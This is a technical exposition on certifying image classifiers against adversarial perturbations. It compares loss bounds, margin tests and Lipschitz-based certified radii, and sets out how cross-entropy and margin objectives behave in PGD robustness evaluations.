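Under any allowed perturbation, the logit difference for class k is at most d_k + A_k. The hard-label loss increases with each difference, so replacing every difference with its upper limit gives a loss at least as high. The theorem covers any loss, including the hinge loss, that increases with the rivals' logits and stays the same when all the logits shift equally.

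This bound is never weaker than the clean loss plus A. To see why, we can treat the A_k as if they were the changes from a single perturbation and apply the exact formula for the loss increase:

log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(d_k + A_k)) = clean loss + log(p_y + Σ_{k≠y} p_k exp(A_k))

The last logarithm is at most A by the maximum bound, and it is strictly less than A if A is positive. Replacing each A_k with A gives the refined bound, so the theorem's bound is also never weaker than the refined bound.

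The improvement is large when the network is confident. In the two-layer network with ε = 0.1, the clean loss is 0.018. With the crude limit A_2 = 0.75, adding A to the clean loss gives a bound of 0.768, while the theorem gives log(1 + exp(−3.25)) = 0.038, close to the true worst-case loss of 0.031. Even a poor limit on the logit differences can give a good limit on the loss, as long as d_k + A_k stays well below zero.

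With three or more classes, the bound can be loose even if every A_k is exact, because one perturbation may not produce all the worst values at once. Suppose there are two rivals, both with d_k = −2, and the attacker controls a single number t between −1 and 1. The perturbation adds 2t to the first rival's logit difference and subtracts 2t from the second's. Each difference can rise to 0, so both limits are exactly 2, but the two can't reach 0 together because raising one lowers the other.

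| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.240 |
| True worst-case loss | 0.702 |
| Loss at the worst logit differences | 1.099 |
| Clean loss plus A | 2.240 |

If every A_k is exact, some allowed perturbation attains the largest of the values d_k + A_k, which we can call w. The worst-case loss is then at least log(1 + exp(w)), and the theorem's bound is at most log(1 + (K − 1) exp(w)), so the bound exceeds the worst-case loss by at most log(K − 1). This limit is 0 for two classes, which makes the bound exact, 2.2 for ten classes, and 6.9 for a thousand. Any further excess comes from A_k that are not exact.

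With a soft label, the loss is the average of the hard-label losses for each class, weighted by the label. We can apply the theorem once for each class with nonzero weight and average the results with the same weights. This requires limits on the logit differences relative to each of those classes. It also loosens the bound further, because the worst perturbation for one class is often not the worst for another.

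Suppose the label in the two-layer network gives probability 0.9 to the first class and 0.1 to the second. With the exact limit of 0.55 in both directions, the averaged bound is 0.484. The true worst-case loss is 0.466, which the attacker reaches by making the network more confident in the first class.

### Bounding the sum of exponentials directly

Xu and colleagues avoid some of this looseness with loss fusion, which doesn't fix each logit difference at its worst value. The hard-label loss is log S, where S = Σ_k exp(z_k − z_y). Loss fusion makes S the network's only output and uses linear relaxation to bound S directly from above. The logarithm of that bound is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

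The relaxation must handle the exponential function as well as ReLU. If a logit difference is between ℓ and u, the exponential curve lies on or below the chord joining its ends, as in the proof of Hoeffding's lemma. The worst-case logit bound amounts to replacing the curve with the constant exp(u), which is above the chord everywhere except at the right-hand end. Because chords are linear, gains and losses in different classes can cancel when we add the chords.

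In the example with two competing rivals, each logit difference lies between −4 and 0. The two chords add up to

2 exp(−4) + (1 − exp(−4)) · (d_2 + d_3 + 8)/4

where d_2 and d_3 are now the perturbed values. Their sum is always −4, whatever t is, so the expression equals 1 + exp(−4) = 1.018. Adding 1 for the true class gives S ≤ 2.018 and a loss of at most 0.702. That is the exact worst case, while the bound from the separate worst values was 1.099.

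Theorem 3 of the paper makes the comparison general. If both methods start from the same lower and upper limits on the logit differences, the fused bound is never larger than the loss at the worst logit differences. (The main text refers to a lower bound on S, which would not work, but the proof correctly uses an upper bound.)

In practice, the methods usually start from different limits. As Xu and colleagues point out, the fused method typically gets its ranges for the logit differences from interval propagation, while the unfused method uses the tighter linear relaxation, so the fused bound can be worse. If interval propagation in our example gave a range of [−5, 1] for each difference instead of [−4, 0], the chords would bound the loss at 1.315. The unfused method with exact limits would still give 1.099.

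The more dependable benefit is speed. With fusion, the backward pass carries coefficients for a single number instead of K logit differences, so the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of classes. Xu and colleagues measured the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set on four graphics cards with 44 GB of memory in total.

| Network | Ordinary training | Linear bounds without fusion | Linear bounds with fusion |
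|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 11.9 s | 56.1 s | 33.4 s |
| ResNeXt | 14.8 s | 132.7 s | 55.8 s |
| WideResNet | 19.4 s | out of memory | 74.8 s |
| DenseNet | 22.1 s | out of memory | 90.8 s |

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. All four networks ran out of memory on it without fusion at the batch size used. With fusion, training took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training.

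### The exact worst case for a linear last layer

If the perturbation acts directly on the inputs to the last layer, the worst-case loss has an exact formula. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) derive it in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* for a different purpose, training classifiers to cope with test data that differs from the training data. They model the difference by letting an adversary move each example's features, which are the inputs to the last layer, by up to ε in some norm.

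Let v_k be class k's row of weights minus the true class's row. Moving the features by a vector s changes the logit difference from d_k to d_k + ⟨v_k, s⟩. To find the worst s, Shen and colleagues rewrite log-sum-exp as a maximum over lists of class weights π that are nonnegative and add up to 1:

log Σ_k exp(r_k) = max over π of [Σ_k π_k r_k + H(π)]

Here H(π) = −Σ_k π_k log π_k is the entropy of the weights. For fixed weights, the expression is linear in s, and the best s adds ε times the dual norm of Σ_k π_k v_k. The dual norm of a vector is the largest dot product it can have with a vector of norm 1. For the ℓ∞ norm it is the ℓ1 norm, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. The exact worst-case loss is therefore

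max over π of [Σ_k π_k d_k + H(π) + ε‖Σ_k π_k v_k‖_*]

where the star marks the dual norm. The formula is exact but not always easy to use. The entropy term is concave in π and the norm term is convex, so a search that climbs uphill may stop at a maximum that is only local.

Shen and colleagues therefore use a simpler upper bound. The norm of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the norms, so we can replace ‖Σ_k π_k v_k‖_* with Σ_k π_k‖v_k‖_*. The maximum over π then turns back into log-sum-exp:

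worst-case loss ≤ log Σ_k exp(d_k + ε‖v_k‖_*)

This is the bound from Theorem 2 of Wong and Kolter with A_k = ε‖v_k‖_*, which for a linear layer is the exact limit on each logit difference. Replacing the norm causes all the remaining looseness. The bound is exact if the rivals' vectors v_k all point in the same direction, because one perturbation is then the worst for every rival. It is also exact with two classes, because there is only one rival. In the example with two competing rivals, the vectors point in opposite directions, and the bound is 1.099 instead of 0.702.

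The formula also applies to a deeper network wherever no ReLU unit changes sign, because the network is linear there. For the two-layer network with ε = 0.1, the effective vector is (−2, 3.5), whose ℓ1 norm is 5.5, so the formula gives the exact change of 0.55. To apply the formula to the last layer alone, we first have to enclose the hidden units' values in a ball. Each value can move by at most 0.15, and the last layer's rows differ by (−3, 2), so the limit is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, the same as the layer-by-layer product gives. The formula is exact for the last layer, so the excess of 0.2 comes entirely from the ball, which includes hidden values that no allowed input produces.

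## When does a bound on the loss prove that the prediction cannot change?

If an upper bound on the worst-case loss is below log 2 (about 0.693), the prediction stays correct under every allowed perturbation. Bounds on the logit differences can often prove this even when the loss bound is far above 0.693, because the same margin is compatible with many different losses.

The hard-label loss is log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(d_k)), and the largest logit difference is −m. The sum has K − 1 positive terms, the largest of which is exp(−m), so it is at least exp(−m) and at most (K − 1) exp(−m). Therefore

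log(1 + exp(−m)) ≤ loss ≤ log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−m))

With two classes the limits are equal, so the margin determines the loss exactly. With more classes, the loss reaches the upper limit when all the rivals have the same logit, and approaches the lower limit when one rival's logit is far above the others. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) have a margin of 3, which puts the loss between 0.049 and 0.095, and the actual loss is 0.066.

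The range is wider with ten classes:

| Margin | Lower limit on the loss | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.370 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 1.865 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 2.762 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 5.203 |

We can also solve the inequalities for the margin:

−log(exp(loss) − 1) ≤ m ≤ log(K − 1) − log(exp(loss) − 1)

If we know only the loss, the margin can lie anywhere in an interval of width log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

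### The thresholds log 2 and log K

If the prediction is wrong or tied, the margin is at most 0 and the loss is at least log 2. A loss below log 2 therefore guarantees a correct prediction. If the prediction is correct, the margin is positive and the loss is below log K, so a loss above log K guarantees a wrong one.

The probabilities give the same thresholds. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves the first by noting that a loss below log 2 means p_y is above ½, so every other class has a probability below ½. A loss above log K means p_y is below 1/K, the average over all classes, so some other class must have a higher probability. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) derives both thresholds and shows that neither can be improved.

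A loss between log 2 and log K does not determine whether the prediction is correct. With ten classes, for example, a loss of 1 means that the true class has probability 0.368. The prediction is correct if the other nine classes share the rest equally, at 0.070 each, but wrong if one of them has probability 0.6. With two classes the thresholds are equal, so the loss determines whether the prediction is correct unless it is exactly log 2, which is a tie.

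In the panda example, the loss on the original photograph was 0.55, which is below log 2, so the prediction must have been correct. The loss on the altered photograph was at least 4.96, but this alone does not prove that the prediction was wrong. GoogLeNet has 1,000 classes, so a correct prediction can have a loss as high as log 1,000, or about 6.91. A loss of 4.96 corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, which can still be the highest of any class. We know that the prediction was wrong only because the paper also gives the confidence for "gibbon".

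These thresholds apply to hard labels. Label smoothing raises the threshold for a guaranteed correct prediction, to 1.083 in the earlier ten-class case.

### Three tests

Suppose we have a proven limit A_k for every rival, and A is the largest of them. There are three ways to use these limits to certify a correct prediction:

- The sum test: clean loss + A < log 2.
- The worst-logit test: log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(d_k + A_k)) < log 2.
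- The margin test: d_k + A_k < 0 for every rival k.

The sum test and the worst-logit test are valid because their left-hand sides are upper bounds on the worst-case loss. The margin test is valid because no allowed perturbation can raise a logit difference above d_k + A_k, so if all these values are negative, the true class keeps the largest logit. This test is the certificate in Corollary 1 of Wong and Kolter, and De Palma uses the same condition with the signs reversed.

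Any input that passes the sum test also passes the worst-logit test, because the loss at the worst logit differences is never more than the clean loss plus A. Any input that passes the worst-logit test also passes the margin test. To see this, we can take exponentials of both sides of the worst-logit test and subtract 1, which gives

Σ_{k≠y} exp(d_k + A_k) < 1

Every term is positive, so each must be below 1, which means every exponent must be negative. With two classes, the sum has only one term, so the worst-logit test and the margin test are equivalent. With more classes, several terms below 1 can add up to more than 1, so an input can pass the margin test but fail the worst-logit test.

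The sum test has a more serious weakness. The clean loss is always positive, so the test can never pass once A reaches 0.693, however large the clean margin is. A network with a margin of 100 fails it at A = 0.7, although a change of 0.7 obviously can't overturn a margin of 100. Taking exponentials shows where the test goes wrong:

(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(d_k)) exp(A) < 2

The 1 in the brackets is the true class's term, which no perturbation can change because d_y is always 0. The sum test still multiplies this term by exp(A), and that product alone is at least 2 when A is at least log 2.

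The refined bound, which leaves the true class's term at 1, removes this ceiling. If we add the refined bound to the clean loss, the total is below log 2 exactly when

A < log(p_y / (1 − p_y))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the true class. This test uses only two numbers, A and p_y. It is stricter than the worst-logit test in general but equivalent to it when all the A_k are equal.

### How much the choice of test matters

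In the two-layer network from the last section, the clean margin is 4 and the clean loss is 0.018. With ε = 0.1, the product of norms gives A = 0.75. The sum test fails because 0.018 + 0.75 = 0.768, which is above log 2 ≈ 0.693. The margin test passes easily because the margin cannot fall below 4 − 0.75 = 3.25.

We can also compare the tests by the largest ℓ∞ radius that each certifies. The product of norms gives A = 7.5ε, while the exact limit is 5.5ε up to the radius where the prediction first changes.

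| Test | With A = 7.5ε | With the exact limit, 5.5ε |
|---|---|---|
| Sum test | 0.090 | 0.123 |
| Worst-logit or margin test | 0.533 | 0.727 |

The prediction can change at a radius of 0.727, so no test can certify a larger radius than the margin test with the exact limit. Switching from the sum test to the margin test increases the certified radius almost sixfold, while replacing the crude limit with the exact one increases it by only about a third.

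The worst-logit test and the margin test can give different results. For example, suppose there are ten classes, every rival's logit is 3 below the true class's, and every A_k is 2.5.

| Test | Value | Must be below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum test | 0.370 + 2.5 = 2.870 | 0.693 | fails |
| Worst-logit test | log(1 + 9 exp(−0.5)) = 1.865 | 0.693 | fails |
| Margin test | −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 | 0 | passes |

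The margin stays at 0.5 or more, so the prediction can't change, but the loss limit is almost three times the threshold. The loss reaches that limit, 1.865, if one perturbation lowers the true class's logit by 2.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The prediction is still correct, because the true class has 15.5% of the probability and each rival has 9.4%. A tighter bound on the loss wouldn't help in that case, because the true worst-case loss lies between log 2 and log 10.

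The worst-logit test always passes if every d_k + A_k is below −log(K − 1), because the K − 1 terms then add up to less than 1. It can therefore require up to log(K − 1) more margin than the margin test does. This extra margin is 2.2 logit units for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, and 6.9 is more than the margin that can be guaranteed for many networks.

An upper limit above log K, such as the sum test's 2.870, doesn't prove that a perturbation can change the prediction.

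### Certificates from separate logit ranges

A margin test can also use a separate range for each logit. The prediction cannot change if the lowest possible value of the true class's logit is above the highest possible value of every rival's. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof-checking language Lean, states this as a theorem.

This version is valid but stricter, because separate ranges include movement that the logits share, which cancels in their difference, as we saw in the last section. If we add 12 times the first hidden unit to both logits of the two-layer network, interval propagation at ε = 0.1 gives a lower bound of 24.75 for the true class's logit and an upper bound of 24.80 for the rival's. The ranges overlap, so the certificate fails, even though the margin still can't fall below 3.25.

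### Certificates without the true label

All three tests require the true label, which we don't have for a new input. We can run the margin test with the network's predicted class in place of y. If the test passes, every input in the ball gets the same prediction, though that prediction may be wrong.

Wong and Kolter use the label-free test to detect attacks. Suppose an attacker changes a correctly classified image by at most ε, and this changes the network's prediction. The original image is within ε of the altered one and has a different prediction, so the altered image must fail the test. The test therefore flags every successful attack of this kind, though it may also flag many harmless images.

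They also used five or six steps of Newton's method to find the largest ε at which each test image passes. For correctly classified handwritten digits, this certified radius was around 0.007 with an ordinarily trained network and about 0.1, the radius used in training, with a network trained on their bound.

### The certified radius

For a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, no search is necessary. We have seen that a perturbation of Euclidean size ε can then raise any logit difference by at most √2 · L · ε. The margin test therefore passes when −m + √2 · L · ε < 0, or

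ε < m / (√2 · L)

The right-hand side is the certified ℓ2 radius. The inequality is strict because the margin might be 0 at exactly this distance, which would be a tie.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) presents this radius as the main result of its tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant. It explains that the margin measures how far the scores can move before the prediction changes, and that dividing by L converts this into a distance in the input. The factor √2 arises because a perturbation can lower the true class's logit and raise a rival's at the same time. If the logit vector moves by a distance of 1, the worst case lowers the true class's logit by 1/√2 and raises the rival's by 1/√2, which changes their difference by √2.

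The factor depends on the norm. Luo and colleagues prove that the radius is m / (2^(1−1/p) · L) when L is a Lipschitz constant in the ℓp norm. For the ℓ∞ norm the factor is 2, because both logits can move by the full amount.

In the two-layer network, m = 4 and L = 2.927, so the certified radius is 0.966. The Euclidean distance to the nearest input with a tied prediction is 0.992.

Once L is known, the certificate takes one pass through the network. A test input counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε if its margin is above √2 · L · ε, so the same margins give the certified accuracy at every radius. Overestimating L makes the certified radius smaller but still valid, whereas underestimating it can make the certificate false. For example, halving L in the two-layer network would give a radius of 1.93, almost twice the distance at which the prediction changes.

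The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too low. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws of this sort in the published code for GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, but more adversarial examples existed within that radius than the certificates allowed. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid this problem.

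A large margin guarantees little unless the Lipschitz constant L is also known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ResNet's figures imply that its Lipschitz constant was at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 100.

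The clean losses are even more misleading, because the ResNet was the fragile network but had a far lower loss. With ten classes, its margin of 10.2 implies a loss of at most 0.0003, while the other network's margin of 0.34 implies a loss of at least 0.54.

### Multiplying all the logits by a constant

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant s changes the loss but not the prediction on any input, so it can't make a network more or less robust. The certified radius also stays the same, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant are both multiplied by s, which cancels. *LiST* (2026) describes the same relationship for temperature scaling, which corrects a network's confidence by dividing the logits by a temperature T. This changes the network's Lipschitz constant from L to L/T.

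The next table shows the effect of rescaling the two-layer network. The last column gives the value in the sum test at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, computed with the product of norms.

| Multiplier s | Clean loss | Margin | L | Certified ℓ2 radius | Clean loss + A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.513 | 0.4 | 0.293 | 0.966 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 2 | 1.463 | 0.966 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 4 | 2.927 | 0.966 | 0.768 |
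| 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 40 | 29.27 | 0.966 | 7.5 |

The sum test fails for the original network but passes when we halve the logits, although halving them doesn't change the prediction for any input. It raises the clean loss by 0.109 but lowers A by 0.375.

Even with rescaling, the sum test can fail where the margin test succeeds. With two classes and a multiplier s, the sum test requires exp(sA) + exp(−s(m − A)) < 2. The left-hand side equals 2 at s = 0 and is convex in s, with an initial slope of 2A − m. It can therefore fall below 2 only if A is less than half the margin m, whereas the margin test requires only A < m.

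If every d_k + A_k is negative, the worst-logit test passes when the logits are multiplied by a large enough s, because every term exp(s(d_k + A_k)) approaches zero as s grows. In the ten-class case, multiplying the logits by 5 lowers the loss limit from 1.865 to 0.553, and the input passes. The margin test gives the same answer as the worst-logit test with an arbitrarily large multiplier, so there is no need to choose one.

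Training can exploit the scale of the logits. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, point out that once a network classifies an image correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy by increasing its weights, without moving the decision boundary away from the image. They propose measuring the effective margin instead:

effective margin = min over k ≠ y of (z_y − z_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖₂

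Here w_k is the gradient of class k's logit with respect to the input. Rescaling the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same constant, so the effective margin stays the same. For the two-layer network, the effective margin is 4/4.031 = 0.992, the exact distance to the boundary. In general it only estimates that distance, because the gradients can change between the image and the boundary. The certified radius uses a limit on the gradients that holds everywhere, so it is never larger than the effective margin.

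Liu and Chan trained networks on handwritten digits with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. With very weak weight decay, the average effective margin on test images was 0.79 and accuracy under a PGD attack was 4.69%. With a hundred times as much weight decay, the margin rose to 1.31 and accuracy under attack to 48.41%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.33% to 96.54%. But the network with the highest average margin, 3.21, classified only 17.83% of the clean digits correctly, so the average effective margin is not a safe measure by itself.

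An earlier paper, *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), treats the scale as a setting to choose. It shows that multiplying the logits by a constant inside the loss is equivalent to changing the Lipschitz constant L, so for networks with L = 1 the multiplier controls how strongly training rewards larger margins. For a two-class network with a single output f(x) and L = 1, the certified radius is |f(x)|, with no factor of √2 because the output is already the difference between the two classes' scores.

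### What a loss bound adds

A bound on the loss is still useful for training, even though the margin test is never worse at certifying predictions. The number of inputs that pass the margin test has zero gradient almost everywhere, because a slight change in the weights doesn't change that number unless an input is exactly on the threshold. The worst-logit loss changes gradually, and every rival contributes to it. Wong and Kolter note that every term in their bound is differentiable, so the usual training methods can reduce it directly. A bound on the margin also changes gradually, and some training losses use it, but it depends only on the closest rival.

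If the worst-case loss is at most B, the true class also has a probability p_y of at least exp(−B) under every allowed perturbation. In the two-layer network at ε = 0.1, the worst-logit loss is 0.038, so this minimum is 96.3%. In the ten-class case, it is only 15.5%. Both inputs have a certificate, but the difference matters to someone who acts only on confident predictions.

Averaging the loss bounds over a test set gives an upper bound on the average worst-case loss. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses the fact that 1 − p_y, the combined probability of the other classes, is never more than the cross-entropy. If the average bound is 0.1, that combined probability is therefore at most 10% on average, even when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of every input.

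The average bound on the worst-case loss also limits the share of inputs that an attacker can make the network misclassify. Each such input has a worst-case loss of at least log 2, so their share is at most the average bound divided by log 2. If the average bound is 0.1, the share is at most 14.4%. But if every input were like the ten-class case, the average bound would be 1.865 and the formula would give a useless 269%, even though every input passes the margin test. It is therefore better to count certified predictions by testing each input separately.

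Sometimes the size of the loss matters more than the predicted class. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) considers changes to the training data instead of the input. It encloses all the weights that training could produce if someone changed up to k training examples, then uses interval propagation to find lower and upper limits on the loss for a fixed test input. The gap between these limits bounds how much those changes could affect the loss on that input. The paper uses these gaps in guarantees about the loss on new data, for which a yes-or-no certificate would not be enough.

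A network with a lower average worst-case loss can still be less robust than another. Le and colleagues prove that, for any positive perturbation radius, there are data and two classifiers such that, under attack, the classifier with the lower average worst-case cross-entropy misclassifies nearly every input and the other misclassifies none.

With two classes, one network can have a lower average worst-case loss than another and also a lower robust accuracy. Suppose the first network misclassifies 99% of the inputs by a tiny margin, with a loss of 0.694 on each, and classifies the other 1% correctly with a loss close to 0. The second network classifies every input correctly by a tiny margin, with a loss of 0.690 on each. If these losses stay the same throughout each ball, the first network has an average worst-case loss of 0.687 and a robust accuracy of 1%, while the second has a loss of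 0.690 and a robust accuracy of 100%.

Le and colleagues also prove that no graded loss can avoid the problem completely. The only losses that always rank classifiers in the same order as their robust error are the error count and the error count multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by an amount that depends only on the label. Using attacks to estimate the worst cases, they found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which cross-entropy and robust error gave opposite rankings.

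## Does the perturbation with the highest loss also have the smallest margin?

With two classes, the allowed perturbation with the highest loss also has the smallest margin, because the hard-label loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), which rises whenever the margin m falls. With three or more classes, the perturbation with the highest loss can differ from the one with the smallest margin.

Suppose there are three classes and the attacker has only two options:

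| Logit differences | Loss | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 1.033 | 0.1 | correct |
| (0.1, −5) | 0.748 | −0.1 | wrong |

Someone who searches for the highest loss will pick the first option and wrongly conclude that the attacker can't change the prediction. The loss increases with the sum of exp(d_k) over the rivals. In the first option, two rivals are just behind the true class and contribute 0.905 each, or 1.81 in total. In the second, one rival is just ahead and contributes 1.105, but the other contributes almost nothing.

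### How far apart the two can be

The limits on the loss at a given margin also limit this disagreement. Let m_L be the margin at the highest-loss perturbation and m_S the smallest margin that any allowed perturbation reaches. The highest loss is at most log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−m_L)), and the loss at the smallest margin is at least log(1 + exp(−m_S)). The first loss is at least as high as the second, so

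m_L − m_S ≤ log(K − 1)

For K = 10 classes, log(K − 1) is about 2.2. If we knew that we had found the perturbation with the highest loss, and its margin was above 2.2, no allowed perturbation could change the prediction. A search that finds the highest loss can miss an error only if that loss is between log 2 and log K, because a loss below log 2 means the prediction is correct and a loss above log K means it is wrong.

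The losses themselves can be much further apart. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) compares two outputs for K classes. In one, every class has probability close to 1/K, with the true class slightly ahead. In the other, the true class and one rival have almost half each, with the rival slightly ahead. With 1,000 classes, the correct prediction has a loss of about 6.9 and the wrong one a loss of about 0.7.

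They also prove that if any allowed perturbation causes an error, the one with the smallest margin does too. To find it, one can search for the largest d_k separately for each rival class and keep the perturbation with the smallest margin. This takes K − 1 searches, and the guarantee holds only if each search finds the true maximum, which PGD may not do.

### How often this happens on real images

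*Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10 with two perturbations of one image at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Under the first, the true class had a probability of 30.25% and its closest rival had 20.24%, so the prediction was correct, with a loss of 1.196. Under the second, the true class had 34.74% and one rival had 57.45%, so the prediction was wrong, although the loss was lower, at 1.057.

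A follow-up paper, *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), looked for such cases in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and put their frequency at 1.5% to 3%. For each of the three networks with published counts, PGD failed on 173 to 215 images that another attack got the network to misclassify. PGD's loss on those images was still higher than the other attack's, by 0.10 to 0.20 on average. These gaps are averages, so PGD may have failed on some of the images simply because it didn't reach a high loss.

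The paper's own results show that searching for a small margin misses some errors that maximizing cross-entropy finds, although the paper calls the cross-entropy objective "unreasonable". On one ResNet-34, PGD with cross-entropy and a margin-based attack both succeeded on 54.71% of the images. PGD alone succeeded on another 1.84%, and the margin attack alone on another 1.57%, so using both finds errors on 58.12% of the images.

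### Why robustness tests use both objectives

In theory the margin is the right objective for finding errors, but an attack has to find its way by following gradients. The two objectives give different directions:

gradient of the loss = Σ_{k≠y} p_k ∇d_k

gradient of −m = ∇d_r, where r is the closest rival

Maximizing cross-entropy pushes up the logits of all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. This lets the attack succeed through any of several classes, but part of each step can go toward classes that will never overtake the true class. Minimizing the margin targets only the wrong class closest to the true class at that step, which may not be the easiest one to push past it.

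With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 1 − p_y times the gradient of the negative margin, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of any entry. In an ℓ∞ ball, PGD usually uses only these signs, so in exact arithmetic it would take the same steps whether it maximized the loss or minimized the margin.

When a prediction is confident, 1 − p_y is tiny. With two classes and a margin of 10, it is 0.000045. This causes the vanishing-gradient problem, which affects any attack whose step size depends on the gradient's length.

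*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) describes the reverse of this problem in targeted attacks, which try to make the network predict a particular wrong class. These attacks reduce the cross-entropy for the target class, so the gradient is large at first and vanishes once the network confidently predicts the target. Using only the gradient's sign doesn't help once the computer has rounded the gradient to zero.

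### Rounding error

In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−m) rounds to 0 when the margin m exceeds about 103. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) shows that the computed cross-entropy gradient is then also zero, so PGD cannot use it to choose a step. The threshold is about 16.6 for 16-bit numbers and 744 for 64-bit numbers.

Rounding can also make the gradient wrong at smaller margins. At a margin of 17 with two classes, 1 + exp(−17) rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed p_y is exactly 1. The true class's part of the gradient, p_y − 1, becomes zero, while the rival's part is still about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The attack's steps are then based only on raising the rival's logit, not on lowering the true class's, so even the signs of the gradient can be wrong.

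One CIFAR-10 network, trained with a method called neural level sets, has gaps in the thousands between its two largest logits. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, report its accuracy under several attacks:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.30% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| PGD with the margin | 40.07% |
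| PGD with cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 40.12% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% |

The fourth row shows that the scale of the logits caused the failure. Dividing them by a suitable number makes cross-entropy about as effective as the margin.

The 2025 analysis also derives how much to rescale. While the prediction is still correct, the part of the gradient that reduces the margin is c(1 − p_y) times the gradient of −m, where c multiplies the logits and p_y is computed after rescaling. If the rounding error is at most ε_max, the relative error is at most ε_max divided by the size of that part. Choosing c to maximise c(1 − p_y) minimises this bound. With two classes, the maximum occurs when the rescaled margin t satisfies t = 1 + exp(−t), so t ≈ 1.28. For a clean margin of 10, this makes c(1 − p_y) about 600 times larger than it is without rescaling.

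The earlier paper set t to 1 after experiments. Recomputing the best t at every step lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255, and gave slightly worse results on both ImageNet networks.

This theory probably gives rounding too large a role on ordinary networks. It assumes a fixed maximum error, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, which suits a subtraction such as p_y − 1. But floating-point numbers mostly keep the same relative accuracy as they get smaller, until they are almost too small to store. Yu and Xu also ran PGD on a TRADES network in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the network's measured robustness hardly changed. If rounding had been the main obstacle, 64-bit arithmetic should have helped the attack.

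Rescaling can also help by changing how the gradient divides its weight among the rivals. If the logit differences are −2 and −4, the first rival gets 7.4 times the second's weight. Halving the logits reduces this ratio to 2.7, so the second rival has more influence on the attack.

### Robust accuracy under each objective

Neither cross-entropy nor the margin is always the stronger objective. Yu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps with each. PGD found more errors with cross-entropy on all five networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by 0.09 to 0.24 percentage points. It found more with the margin on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255, by 0.8 to 2.7 points on all of those except the neural-level-sets network.

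Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose a compromise, the probability margin. It is the largest rival's probability minus the true class's, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Its gradient is

p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_r ∇(log p_r)

where r is again the closest rival. The first part lowers the true class's probability and the second raises the rival's. The ordinary margin objective adds the same two gradients with equal weights. The probability margin doesn't cure vanishing gradients, however. With two classes, its gradient is 2p_y(1 − p_y)∇d_r, which is also tiny when the network is confident.

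They tested 29 of the most robust networks on RobustBench with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Each attack took 100 steps, with a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table averages their results over the networks for each dataset, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Networks | Cross-entropy | Margin | Probability margin | AutoAttack |
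|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.4% | 68.4% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1% | 38.2% | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.4% | 55.6% | 54.2% | 53.5% |

The probability margin gave the lowest accuracy of the three objectives on every network. On ImageNet, cross-entropy beat the ordinary margin on six of the eleven networks. Most of the difference between their average accuracies comes from one network, which had 67.24% accuracy under cross-entropy and 59.56% under the margin. Without that network, the averages are 55.3% and 55.2%.

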